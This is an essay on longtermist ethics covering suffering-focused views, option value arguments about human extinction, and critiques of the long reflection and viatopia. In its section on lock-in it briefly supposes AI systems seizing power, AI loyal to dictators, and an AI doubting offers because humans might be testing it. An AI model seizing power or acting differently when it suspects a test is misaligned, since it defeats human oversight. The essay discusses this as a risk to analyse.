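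Even a very effective remedy won't satisfy everyone. Before the correction, the civilisation is worth having for anyone who gives suffering less than 8 times the weight of happiness. The correction raises that limit to 80 times. Someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness would still value the corrected civilisation at −20. For those who think no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, the only relevant question is whether any extreme suffering remains.

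All this assumes that people use the remedy. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, because it seemed to relieve pain. Surgeons went on operating on fully conscious patients for more than forty years. In the tenfold column, if there is a probability *p* that people use the remedy, the expected value of the original civilisation is

−20 + 90*p*

which is positive only if *p* is above about 22%. Enlarging discoveries rarely have this problem, since somebody usually profits from using them. Correcting discoveries are just as attractive when the people who would benefit can pay or vote, but much less so when the beneficiaries are chickens.

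### Why surprises might lean towards good

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill is optimistic mainly because people sometimes do things just because they are good, but rarely do things just because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities were mostly means to other aims or side effects of pursuing them. He infers that a "eutopia", one of the best possible futures, is much more likely than an "anti-eutopia", one of the worst. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* argues that if humanity is ethical by default, we should start by expecting a good future, and the burden of proof is on pessimists.

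If this is right, most new abilities will reach people who would rather use them well. That preference also affects which discoveries people make. Governments and charities spend large sums on research into curing diseases and relieving pain, and hardly anyone pays for research whose ultimate purpose is to create misery. Many of the beings who can suffer can also defend their own interests, and they gain from cooperating with others. To the extent that this stays true, they will resist harmful discoveries and support helpful ones.

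Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept MacAskill's asymmetry but not his conclusion. One of their reasons is that the best and worst futures may both be so unlikely that the futures in between matter more. Suppose that a eutopia worth +100 has a probability of 5%, an anti-eutopia worth −300 has a probability of 0.1%, and mildly bad futures worth −10 have the remaining 94.9%. The eutopia is then fifty times as likely as the anti-eutopia, but the expected value of the future is about −4.8.

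Their main reply is that harming people is easier than benefiting them. Anyone with a car could kill several people in a crowd on any day, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save that many. Living bodies and ecosystems need many parts to work together, and damage to one part can stop the whole. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they will often do great damage to others for a small gain. Accidents are more likely to hurt than to help because there are many more ways for things to go badly, and the damage often can't be undone.

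Persson and Savulescu think this explains why humans have invented weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good. The smallpox vaccine is a fairly good counterexample. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and nobody has caught it naturally since the 1970s. But eradicating it took nearly two centuries after Edward Jenner's first vaccination and needed the help of almost every country, whereas a nuclear bomb can destroy a city in a moment. So the example partly supports them, because the great benefit was possible but much harder to achieve.

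Persson and Savulescu's argument shows more clearly that good things are fragile than that suffering will grow. A factory farm needs feed, ventilation, transport and power, so an accident can stop it as easily as it can stop a hospital. A civilisation that keeps trillions of minds in misery would also have to keep its machines running. If surprises mostly break things, they will break some terrible things, though the breakdown itself may be painful. Persson and Savulescu admit that painlessly ending all life in a hellish world could do great good. They set this aside because they are considering futures that are better than nothing, but that is harder to do for someone with a suffering-focused view.

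They recommend moral enhancement, including biological enhancement, to make people less partial, and perhaps cognitive enhancement to help them predict the effects of their actions. These would be unusual correcting discoveries because they would change the people who decide how to use all the others, but people who are still partial would first have to choose to use them.

### Why surprises might lean towards bad

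The motivational asymmetry is mainly a reason to expect less harm that people want for its own sake, but most large harms have other causes. *Non-Negligible*, a Center for Reducing Suffering essay on risks of astronomical suffering, uses Tobias Baumann's classification of how suffering arises. Agents may inflict it on purpose or cause it as a by-product of pursuing something else, or it may arise without any agents, as most wild animal suffering does. Good intentions offer little protection against by-products, and they help wild animals only if somebody decides to intervene. Even deliberate cruelty doesn't require anyone to value suffering. If a new technology made it easy to create minds that can suffer, someone could threaten to torture them to extort people who cared about them.

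The essay also points out that there are many separate routes to enormous suffering, including some that depend on technologies nobody has invented. If there were 50 independent routes with a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one of them would happen is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

That is a good reason not to dismiss the whole category just because each story sounds far-fetched. But it isn't evidence that unforeseen discoveries favour bad outcomes, because the probabilities of 50 unlikely routes to enormous happiness add up in the same way.

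Unforeseen discoveries may favour bad outcomes because they can create new kinds of victims. When people first invent a machine that might be conscious, they will have no agreed way to tell whether it suffers and no laws to protect it, and they will probably have a commercial reason to think it doesn't suffer. If it can't protest, there will be none of the pressure from victims that helped to end many past injustices. People will also fail at first to recognise a new kind of happy mind, but ignoring happiness does less harm than ignoring pain. So the period just after such a discovery may be especially dangerous, even if people eventually behave well.

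Tomasik estimates that if humans or their descendants colonise space, there is about a 70% chance that this will cause more suffering than it prevents. He considers ways colonisation could reduce suffering, such as the philosopher David Pearce's idea of "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on other planets. But we haven't found animals on other planets, and any that exist may not be conscious. Environmentalists might also want to leave them alone. Spreading life from Earth, by contrast, would certainly spread creatures that can suffer.

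His strongest reason is that a spacefaring civilisation could use much more of its star's light than life on a planet does, and could run digital minds with that energy. The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A civilisation that used a thousandth of the Sun's output would have roughly two million times as much energy, so the suffering per unit of energy would have to fall about two-millionfold for the total to stay the same. That could happen if most of the energy went to machines that feel nothing, or if engineers learned to build minds that can't suffer.

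Tomasik's 70% estimate covers only total suffering, not happiness. In the table, the thousandfold enlargement increases suffering from 10 to 10,000 units, yet someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should still welcome it. So a person could think the estimate too low and still strongly favour colonising space. The estimate also doesn't measure whether black swans tend to be good or bad, since it rests mostly on scenarios Tomasik can already describe.

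A discovery about aliens could even reverse Tomasik's conclusion. He supposes that aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering if they colonised our part of the universe, and that humans would cause 0.5 if human values stayed in control and 1 if they didn't. With an even chance of each, human colonisation would cause 0.75 units on average. It would therefore reduce suffering if the chance that aliens would come in our absence were above 75%. He doubts that anyone can justify so high a figure today, but astronomers could find evidence that would.

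Unforeseen discoveries seem more likely than not to increase suffering moderately, because people tend to use new power to do more of everything. Whether the discoveries are bad overall depends on how much happiness they also bring and how that happiness compares with the suffering, which no discovery in physics will settle. Someone who cares mostly about happiness could expect the same increase in suffering and still look forward to the discoveries.

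### When a surprise becomes manageable

Much of the harm from a black swan comes from people being unprepared, and reflection can help them prepare sooner. Taleb observes that the tsunami of December 2004 would have done much less damage if people had expected it, because fewer of them would have lived near the shore and there would have been a warning system. He goes too far when he adds that what you know cannot really hurt you, since people die of foreseeable causes every day.

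Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons in the late 1920s as a safe alternative to poisonous refrigerants. Nobody expected them to damage the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Two chemists warned of the danger in 1974, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict the chemicals two years later. A civilisation with more scientists and better instruments might have found the problem before selling the chemicals.

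In that case, the people who had to act were among those at risk, and industry could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. A surprise that hurts only digital minds or animals would be harder to manage, because the people who understood the harm would not be its victims. Someone has to notice the suffering, find a remedy, and persuade others to use it. If the chance of noticing is 80%, of then finding a remedy 70%, and of then persuading others 40%, the chance of all three is about 22%, which is roughly the break-even point for the civilisation that values suffering tenfold. Perfect noticing would raise this to only 28%, but doubling the chance of persuading others would raise it to 45%. Greater intelligence would probably help most with noticing the suffering and finding a remedy. The ethicists condemned meat and still ate it, which suggests that intelligence might do little to make people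 use the remedy.

The order of discoveries matters too. If the thousandfold enlargement comes first and the correction five years later, the civilisation loses a total of 100,000 units at tenfold weights, which it could then make up in less than two years. If the correction takes a century, the loss is 2 million units and making it up takes nearly 29 years. Many people with suffering-focused views would deny that later happiness makes up for earlier suffering at all. A later correction also can't undo some enlargements, because nobody can call back a probe that is already carrying life to another star.

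People can therefore prepare for harmful surprises before they know what they will be. They can test a new power on a small scale, look for victims who can't complain, and decide in advance what would make them stop. A civilisation that has overlooked its suffering loses 20 units a year at the original scale while it finds out, and 20,000 a year after the enlargement.

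## Is the chance to decide later a reason to preserve humanity?

Someone who can't tell whether a long future would be good or bad might still want humanity to survive, because survivors could study the question and act on the answer, while extinction would permanently remove that choice. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open so that someone can make it later with better knowledge. For example, a town that isn't sure whether it needs an old forest has some reason to leave it standing, since it can cut down the trees next year but can't restore the old forest once they're gone.

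Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* mentions other reasons to value human survival, including the number of flourishing lives the future could contain and the value of conserving humanity itself. Mogensen adds that not everyone is sure extinction would be regrettable. The option value argument is meant to persuade even those who are unsure.

Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and steer the future. He concluded that we must prevent existential catastrophes, including extinction. MacAskill wrote a year later that if we survive, we can always let ourselves go extinct later or, more realistically, greatly reduce our numbers. Rozendal examines both versions of the argument in *Uncertainty About the Expected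 Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (2019), in a section called *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. Most of the debate is about whether our descendants should spread into space or stay where they are, a milder choice than whether to go extinct.

### Good's theorem

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who will use it to choose by her own values. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

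Suppose you have to pick one of several acts and can first run a free test. Write P(*e*) for the probability of a result *e*, and U(*a*, *e*) for how good act *a* would be, by your own values, if the result were *e*. If you choose now, you must pick one act to cover every possible result, so the most you can expect is

max over *a* of [ Σ P(*e*) × U(*a*, *e*) ]

If you run the test first, you can pick a different act for each result, and you can expect

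Σ P(*e*) × [ max over *a* of U(*a*, *e*) ]

The expected value of deciding after the test is never lower than that of deciding without it, because whatever the result, you can still do what you would have done without the test. It is higher if some result would give you a reason to do something else.

The proof assumes that the same values govern both choices. If somebody else chooses after seeing the result, you can expect only

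Σ P(*e*) × U(*b*(*e*), *e*)

where *b*(*e*) is the act that the other person picks on learning *e*. This can be much worse than choosing blindly yourself. A vegetarian might order dinner by phone without seeing the menu, or let her brother order when he gets to the restaurant. He will know far more about the food, and he will order her the steak.

A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* says the argument works best if they personally get to choose later, but humanity is a very different agent from them. The commenter adds that we would not be reassured if machines that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips first reflected at length on whether to make them green or blue.

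Someone who wants to follow her idealised values can partly answer this. Her descendants don't have to share her present opinions, as long as their reflection leads them roughly where hers would have led. But then the argument depends on convergence, which we have little evidence for.

The theorem has other conditions. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves states it for someone who revises her beliefs by the standard rule of conditionalization, and extends it to uncertain evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs or desires. DiGiovanni thinks our beliefs about the far future should be imprecise, so an altruist who agrees with him can't rely on the theorem even if she expects to make the later choice herself. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false when stated without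 restrictions.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, also think the theorem may be false. In their view, gathering information before you decide is rational only when it is a way to make your act depend on the answer to a question. This is a useful test for the option value argument. If our descendants would expand into space whatever they learned about it, their learning would add nothing to the value of keeping the choice open.

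### An example with numbers

Suppose that expansion into space has a 0.6 probability of being worth +100 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −100, and that stopping is worth 0. The table shows how the expected value of survival depends on how well our descendants reflect.

| What the survivors do | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Always expand | 60 − 40 | +20 |
| Stop in every bad world | 60 − 0 | +60 |
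| Reflect perfectly in a random half of worlds, and expand in the rest | 60 − 0.5 × 40 | +40 |
| Stop in only 10% of the bad worlds | 60 − 0.9 × 40 | +24 |
| Stop in 10% of the bad worlds and, by mistake, in 10% of the good ones | 0.9 × 60 − 0.9 × 40 | +18 |

If reflection works perfectly, the option to decide later triples the value of survival. If reflection works only in a random half of worlds, the option is worth 20 points. If it works in only a tenth of the bad worlds, the option is worth 4 points, and a few mistakes in the good worlds make it worse than having no option.

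More generally, if the survivors stop in a fraction *b* of the bad worlds and a fraction *g* of the good ones, the option is worth

40*b* − 60*g*

so it helps only if *b* is more than one and a half times *g*. Stopping by mistake is a real possibility. Rozendal points out that leaving the option open also means that a small group of determined people could make humanity extinct when the future looked overwhelmingly good.

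The option matters more to a pessimist because it can change her decision, whereas an optimist would favour survival even without it. If we swap the probabilities, so that expansion is bad with a probability of 0.6, survival without the option is worth −20. If the survivors reflect perfectly and stop in every bad world, it is worth +40, but if they stop in only 10% of the bad worlds, it is worth −14. They would have to stop in more than a third of the bad worlds to make survival worthwhile. However, the pessimist is also likely to have less confidence than the optimist that her descendants will use the option well.

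### Missing where it is most needed

In the third row of the table, good reflection is equally common in good and bad worlds. The critics think this assumption is badly wrong because the things that make a future bad also tend to prevent people from correcting it.

Rozendal divides future civilisations by whether they are able to change course and whether they are motivated to. Only a civilisation that is both able and motivated can use the option to decide later. But if our descendants were wise enough to recognise a bad future and coordinated enough to abandon it, their future would probably not be bad in the first place. We have most reason to fear futures in which civilisations are powerful but unwise or badly coordinated.

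Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz made this objection in 2018, in an essay that otherwise defends efforts to prevent extinction. They argue that our descendants would create option value only if they had better values or knowledge than ours, cared enough about others to give up the profits of expansion, and coordinated well enough to stop any group from expanding on its own. They consider these conditions fairly demanding, and think that people who met them all would probably colonise space in a fairly decent way if they did it at all. They expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI with the wrong goals, who would make worse decisions than we would today.

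They illustrate this with some invented values for colonising space:

| | Indifferent agents in charge | Good agents in charge |
|---|---|---|
| If preventing disvalue matters most | −100 | −10 |
| On a more balanced view | −5 | +100 |

The option to decide later changes only the −10, which would become 0 because good agents who concluded that preventing disvalue mattered most would stay at home. The −100 would remain because indifferent agents would not stop. In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the value of the future between −0.9 and +0.9 with 90% confidence. They estimated the option's value at 0.07, which they call fairly moderate and very uncertain.

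Gloor objects to the advice that people draw from the argument. Some argue that even a 1–20% credence in views that put great weight on creating a flourishing future is enough to make reducing extinction risk a top priority. They expect that if suffering turned out to matter most, our descendants would discover this and act on it. Gloor replies that under this plan, people would follow a suffering-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed, and never otherwise". He thinks most of the expected suffering comes from futures that go wrong by accident and can no longer be corrected, rather than from futures that careful and compassionate thinkers control.

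Tomasik puts more weight on motivation. If he is right that a moral truth wouldn't motivate people who didn't already care, the option could be missing even if people controlled the future and had time to think about it. The commenter on the option value post agrees, and suspects that reflective humans might accept enormous suffering for enormous benefits, endorse harsh retribution, or value free will above preventing harm.

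The objection is even stronger if bad futures differ in severity. Suppose the 0.4 probability of a bad world divides into a 0.3 probability of a mildly bad one, worth −20, and a 0.1 probability of a terrible one, worth −340. The expected loss is still 40 points, 6 from the mild worlds and 34 from the terrible ones. If people stop in every mild world and in none of the terrible ones, they use the option in three quarters of bad worlds but avoid only 15% of the expected loss. Survival is then worth +26.

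The strength of the objection depends on why bad futures are bad. A fairly decent civilisation could run billions of digital minds without realising that they suffered, and it would be willing and able to stop once it found out. Governments were in roughly this position with chlorofluorocarbons, and they acted within a few years of learning about the ozone hole. If most bad futures resulted from ignorance, the chance to decide later would be very valuable. Brauner, Grosse-Holz and Gloor all think that indifference and loss of control are the larger dangers. That seems plausible given how people treat farmed animals, but none of them can measure how large these dangers are.

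### Other reasons to prevent extinction

Brauner and Grosse-Holz still conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk do good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences. Their assessments range from roughly neutral, for people who care overwhelmingly about preventing disvalue, to extremely good. Their case rests mainly on considerations other than the chance to decide later.

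One consideration is a version of MacAskill's asymmetry. Our descendants may want different things from us, but they are unlikely to want exactly what we most object to. A second is that the universe may not stay empty if humans die out. Another species might evolve on Earth, or aliens or a runaway AI might colonise the same region, probably with values further from ours. Someone who expects human colonisation to be bad should expect colonisation by these others to be worse, so this second consideration does the most to change pessimists' minds.

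Brauner and Grosse-Holz also suggest that the universe may already contain suffering, or something else of moral importance, that our descendants could relieve. In a calculation they describe as wild guesses, future agents devote 40 times as many resources to aims we would endorse on reflection as to opposite aims, and humanity relieves about twice as much disvalue as it creates.

Finally, most efforts to prevent extinction have other benefits. Nuclear wars and pandemics are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values and less trust. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing such catastrophes adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to promote peace and cooperation between countries.

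### DiGiovanni's critique

DiGiovanni replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in an essay of his own. He thinks that their conclusion is not robust, partly because it depends on simply adding up happiness and suffering. His main moral argument is about what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Compare two populations:

- In the first, a million people have wonderful lives, worth +100 each, and nobody suffers. The total is 100 million.
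- In the second, ten million people live in agony, at −100 each, and 200 billion others have lives barely worth living, at +0.01 each. The total is 1,000 million.

If we simply add up the good and the bad, the second population is ten times better. DiGiovanni finds this very hard to accept, and he defends views on which no amount of happiness or any other good can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. On these views, a large and mostly happy future could still be bad overall. He admits that his alternatives have awkward implications too. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory of population can satisfy five principles that each look very hard to deny, so every theory must reject at least one of them. DiGiovanni infers that we should be quite uncertain, and that people who count happiness and suffering equally should therefore become less confident that preventing extinction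 is good.

He has a separate argument for people who don't share his emphasis on suffering. Many of them believe that value is complex, so that a very good world needs freedom, knowledge, friendship and much else besides pleasure. What makes a world bad seems simpler. The philosopher Thomas Hurka observes that a world of only intense, mindless pleasure would not be very good, but a world of only intense pain would be very bad. If so, a future that went moderately wrong could lose most of what makes a future good without losing anything that makes one bad. This doesn't follow for people who value pleasure for its own sake, however simple it is.

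DiGiovanni also disputes some of the estimates. Suppose that human colonisation would be bad, that nonhumans would colonise space in our absence with a probability of *p*, and that their colonisation would be *x* times as bad as ours. Preventing human extinction then reduces the harm only if

*x* > 1/*p*

Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that *p* is about 30%, so nonhumans would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as humans. The threshold may be even higher, because nonhumans would probably start millions of years later and reach less of the universe. DiGiovanni doesn't see good evidence that nonhumans would be so much worse.

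He also thinks the ratio of 40 to 1 is too optimistic, and would go no higher than 10 to 1. With their other guesses unchanged, humanity would then relieve only about half as much disvalue as it created. The people who spread furthest will probably be those who most want life to spread, so their attempts to help might increase the number of beings who suffer. This also counts against relying on the chance to decide later, since the people deciding whether to stop would have inherited a strong wish to expand.

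Changing one guess from 40 to 10 reverses the result, which suggests that the calculation is weak evidence for either side. DiGiovanni's other point is stronger. Even if preventing extinction does good in expectation, another use of the same effort might do more. Brauner has said he too is more confident that preventing extinction is good than that it is the best thing to work on.

### What remains of the option

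Gloor accepts that some option value survives his objection, for three reasons. The first is that a careful civilisation could still face serious dangers after a long period of reflection, and would handle them better than a careless one. It might, for example, have to decide how to deal with aliens.

Gloor's second reason is that our descendants will know more about the world, and a discovery could change which dangers matter. He mentions anthropics, the study of what we can infer from our own existence, and the ethics of infinite worlds. People might learn that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere is a larger risk than causing it themselves, but they could act on that only if humanity still existed.

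A third, less obvious reason is that the views people reach after reflection may be correlated with how good the future is by those same views. Suppose there is an even chance that our descendants will conclude, after reflection, that creating flourishing lives matters most. By that standard, the future is worth 100 if they do, because they will work to create such lives, and 20 if they don't. Averaging the two gives 60. But someone who accepts the standard only if people would adopt it after reflection should use 100, because the standard applies only in the cases where the future is worth 100.

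Gloor thinks these reasons make preventing extinction quite a bit more important. They don't make it the top priority for someone with only a small credence in the views that favour a large future, but they become highly relevant as that credence grows.

None of these authors concludes that anyone should try to cause extinction. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* explicitly rejects that conclusion and recommends more work on the quality of the future. Tomasik wants to make an intergalactic future good if it happens, without opposing other people's hopes of space travel. DiGiovanni argues that deliberately raising the risk of extinction would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, betray people with other values, and perhaps cause disasters that leave survivors in a worse world. Gloor says that altruists who focus on suffering should not increase extinction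 risk, and should try to reduce suffering in ways that other people can support.

The argument is flawed when it equates preserving humanity with preserving humanity's ability to choose well. Bostrom's reasoning supports preserving that ability, which requires survival but also more than survival. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* compares reducing extinction risk to "buying lottery tickets over the distribution of possible futures", since a future can become more likely without becoming better. The center's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* adds that humans could survive and still lose the choice, for example if AI permanently took power from them, or if settlers spread so far apart before reflecting that they could no longer coordinate.

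Humanity could also lose some of its ability to choose even if it never comes close to extinction. Gloor guesses there is at least an 80% chance that a large pandemic or nuclear war would only delay the colonisation of space. If he is right, preventing one might matter in the long term mainly because it changes who colonises space, and with what values and institutions.

Suppose that, in the numerical example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and survivors would stop in 10% of the bad worlds. The table compares what we would gain by raising each figure by one percentage point.

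| | Optimist (expansion is 60% likely to be good) | Pessimist (40% likely to be good) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | +0.24 | −0.14 |
| Share of bad worlds in which survivors stop | +0.32 | +0.48 |

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether a better chance of survival is an improvement, but both would see an improvement if survivors became better at recognising a bad future and turning back. The table doesn't show how hard each percentage point would be to gain. We know several practical ways to make a pandemic less likely, but far less about how to make a civilisation willing to turn back.

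## What could stop reflection from guiding the future?

People can turn back from a bad future only if they still control events. A civilisation might reflect well and want to act on its conclusions, but find that an earlier generation had already made the decisions that mattered. Ord and MacAskill proposed the long reflection to prevent this.

### The long reflection

Ord sets out three steps. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe is low and stays low. (He puts the risk for this century at about one in six.) People then spend a long time working out what would make the future go well, and only afterwards take large irreversible actions, such as settling other star systems.

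*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces the definition of the long reflection from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The definition allows for improved cognitive ability and gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that should wait. Ordinary life could continue during the reflection. Ord expects people to keep pursuing knowledge, prosperity and justice, and many to take only a passing interest in the philosophy.

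Estimates of how long reflection would take vary enormously. Ord has written of centuries or more. MacAskill once imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere suggested perhaps a million years. These figures are easier to defend as an acceptable delay than as a forecast. If civilisation can last a billion years, 10,000 years is a thousandth of one percent of that. The expansion of the universe carries a few galaxies out of our reach every year, but billions remain reachable, so we would lose less than a hundred-thousandth of them by waiting 10,000 years.

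As AI has improved, some people have come to expect a much shorter reflection, perhaps only weeks, because many fast AIs would do most of the thinking. A reflection that short would be much easier to protect, but it would depend on AIs whose moral conclusions we can't yet check.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible version of viatopia, his name for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future. In the Forethought essay, he compares viatopia to high ground, which lost hikers know they should climb to for a view even if they don't know where they ought to go. He contrasts this with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism is inadequate when many huge problems arrive together, because it gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to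 gain wisdom.

Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. These goods are attractive because they help with almost any aim, but that includes bad aims. Abundance and technology would also help a society that wanted to run vast numbers of suffering minds. Viatopia therefore depends heavily on MacAskill's other conditions, which concern how people reflect and decide together, and on enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

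Stability of this kind is a partial lock-in. MacAskill accepts this in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026. He compares his proposal to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, where delegates fixed a process for making decisions and left most of the decisions to later generations.

The Constitution's framers also fixed some of the results. They stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any earlier amendment to that clause. The designers of a viatopia would face similar temptations, and they couldn't avoid every moral question. They would have to decide whether digital minds could vote and whether anyone would represent animals. These are among the questions they would want later generations to reflect on.

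### Hanson on world government

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that people underestimate what a pause would involve. Millions of small choices about work, family and technology add up within decades to changes that nobody could practically undo, so a pause would have to prevent far more than a few unusual events such as nuclear war. For example, nobody chose to make modern life depend on cars or the internet, and reversing either would now be hugely expensive. To stop such changes for centuries, a world government would have to supervise daily life very closely.

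That government would itself alter the future. People who grew up under it would get used to a static world of moral discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also considers how people might carry out the proposal in ways its author never intended.

One reply, in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that Hanson has different values. He has described a future dominated by computer copies of human brains that would contain little of what most people now care about, and he doesn't seem to think it would be bad. That may explain why the benefits of a long reflection impress him so little. But it doesn't answer his point about enforcement, which would be just as serious for someone who cared deeply about present values.

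A better reply is that a government could leave ordinary cultural change alone and block only a short list of steps, such as launching self-replicating probes or giving one person permanent control of an army. States already do something similar in Antarctica, where a treaty in force since 1961 has frozen territorial claims and banned military bases, and a later agreement prohibits mining. But nobody has yet had much to gain by breaking those rules. A short list would also let values drift during the pause, and some of that drift might be as hard to reverse as the steps on the list.

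### Stocker on the order of steps

Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity can make itself safe before it makes any momentous decisions. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is the sort of question the long reflection is supposed to examine. MacAskill has also suggested that the people reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence, but whether humans should change themselves in this way is another such question.

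A defender can say that early decisions only need to be reversible. Later generations could dissolve a world government if it had built-in ways to do so. Stocker's point is stronger for changes to human nature, because people who had altered their motives might not want to change back.

Stocker also asks why anyone would keep to the plan. Some 500 generations would have to give up opportunities to benefit people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Each group would know that the first to reach the galaxy might gain an enormous advantage, and the more likely it seemed that somebody would break the pause, the less reason everyone else would have to wait. He concludes that everybody would believe the long reflection had no chance of being completed unless authoritarian institutions enforced it.

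Groups can cooperate on a pause for reflection without a dictator, but this depends on how many groups could break the pause and how well they can watch one another. Suppose each group would gain 10 from a completed reflection, 6 from breaking off and expanding first, and nothing if another group expanded first. A group should wait if it is more than 60% confident that all the others will wait. If each group is 99% likely to wait, a group facing 10 others can be about 90% confident and should wait, but a group facing 100 others can be only 37% confident and should expand.

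The pause would also have to last. If the chance of a breach is one in a thousand each year, the pause has a 90% chance of lasting a century but less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000 years.

Stocker thinks the best reply is that the reflection could be short. He cites an estimate that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thought in a millionth of a second. But people would still have to build such a computer before any rival did something irreversible, so the problem about the order of steps remains.

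Stocker doubts that more computation would necessarily produce better philosophy. Aristotle defended slavery, on which his society depended, and the philosophers of the long reflection might defend their own society just as blindly. If they reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, they would have a strong motive to conclude that those AIs didn't matter.

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher with a suffering-focused view, suspects that the power to create the conditions for a long reflection may be an illusion. Humanity has no central decision-maker that can choose to pause. Governments, companies and individuals each control a little, so there may be nobody able to carry out a plan addressed to all of them. The Antarctic and ozone treaties show that states can sometimes act together on one well-defined problem, but neither required them to control the direction of civilisation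 as a whole.

### Lock-in by a few people or by AI

A small group could make reflection irrelevant by taking power permanently. Many dictators have wanted to do this, but they die, their officials disobey and their subjects revolt. Stalin's successors, for example, began releasing his prisoners within weeks of his death.

AI could weaken all of these limits. Loyal AI soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI officials could preserve a dead ruler's instructions exactly. Suppose death, coups and revolts together give a regime a 3% chance of ending each year. It has an even chance of lasting about 23 years. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years.

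A ruler with that much time could still reflect, but in the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill gives reasons to expect little from this. He thinks any single person probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflection. Those who win absolute power are also worse than average, since ruthlessness helps them win it. And people reflect more naturally when they need to persuade one another, while a dictator has no one who will argue with him.

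He therefore wants power to stay widely distributed. Many people who worry about extinction want the opposite, because each additional group with a dangerous technology could cause a catastrophe. If each of 20 groups has a 2% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. So Ord's first stage would go better with few powerful groups, but his second needs many independent ones.

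One compromise is for a coalition of democracies to build the most powerful AI together. MacAskill argues that any one democracy might turn authoritarian, but that several are unlikely to do so at once. If each of five countries independently had a 10% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be one in 100,000. The risks would not really be independent, because authoritarian movements spread across borders and the countries would all be relying on the same AI. The coalition would still probably be safer than one government acting alone, and its members would be less likely to agree on an AI loyal to a single head of state.

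AI systems could also take power for themselves. MacAskill thinks we could make this less likely by training AIs to avoid large gambles and then offering them deals. An AI with an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars would reject any offer below $500 trillion if it valued every dollar equally, but a cautious one might accept far less. The AI might not believe the offer, though, since people control nearly everything it sees and could be testing it.

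Lock-in could happen without anyone seizing power. MacAskill expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI advisers whose character a few people at a few companies have chosen. If most people get their moral advice from similar systems, they could come to share those systems' blind spots. He wants AIs that help users reflect and consider other people, without promoting one moral view. This seems better than an AI that preaches or one that simply obeys, although developers would still decide what counts as helping someone reflect.

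### Competition that favours spread

Values can also disappear because the people who hold them are outnumbered. The Shakers, an American religious sect, required celibacy and have dwindled from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today. The Amish, who have large families, have grown from about 5,000 to 400,000 in roughly a century. Neither outcome depended on which group had thought more carefully about how to live.

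The same process could defeat a civilisation that pauses to reflect. Suppose people who wait own 99% of its resources, while the owners of the remaining 1% expand and double their holdings every century. After about 660 years, the two groups own equal amounts. After 1,000 years, the expanders own 91% of the total. A minority of any size that keeps growing faster than the rest will eventually dominate unless someone stops it.

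Reflective people could respond by expanding just as fast and postponing their moral questions until they have secured their share. They don't need worse values to grow quickly if they are willing to copy what works. But if fast growth requires using minds that might suffer, or launching probes nobody can recall, they must do these things before they have reflected on whether they should. Constant competition could also continue after the first wave of expansion, leaving no safe moment to stop.

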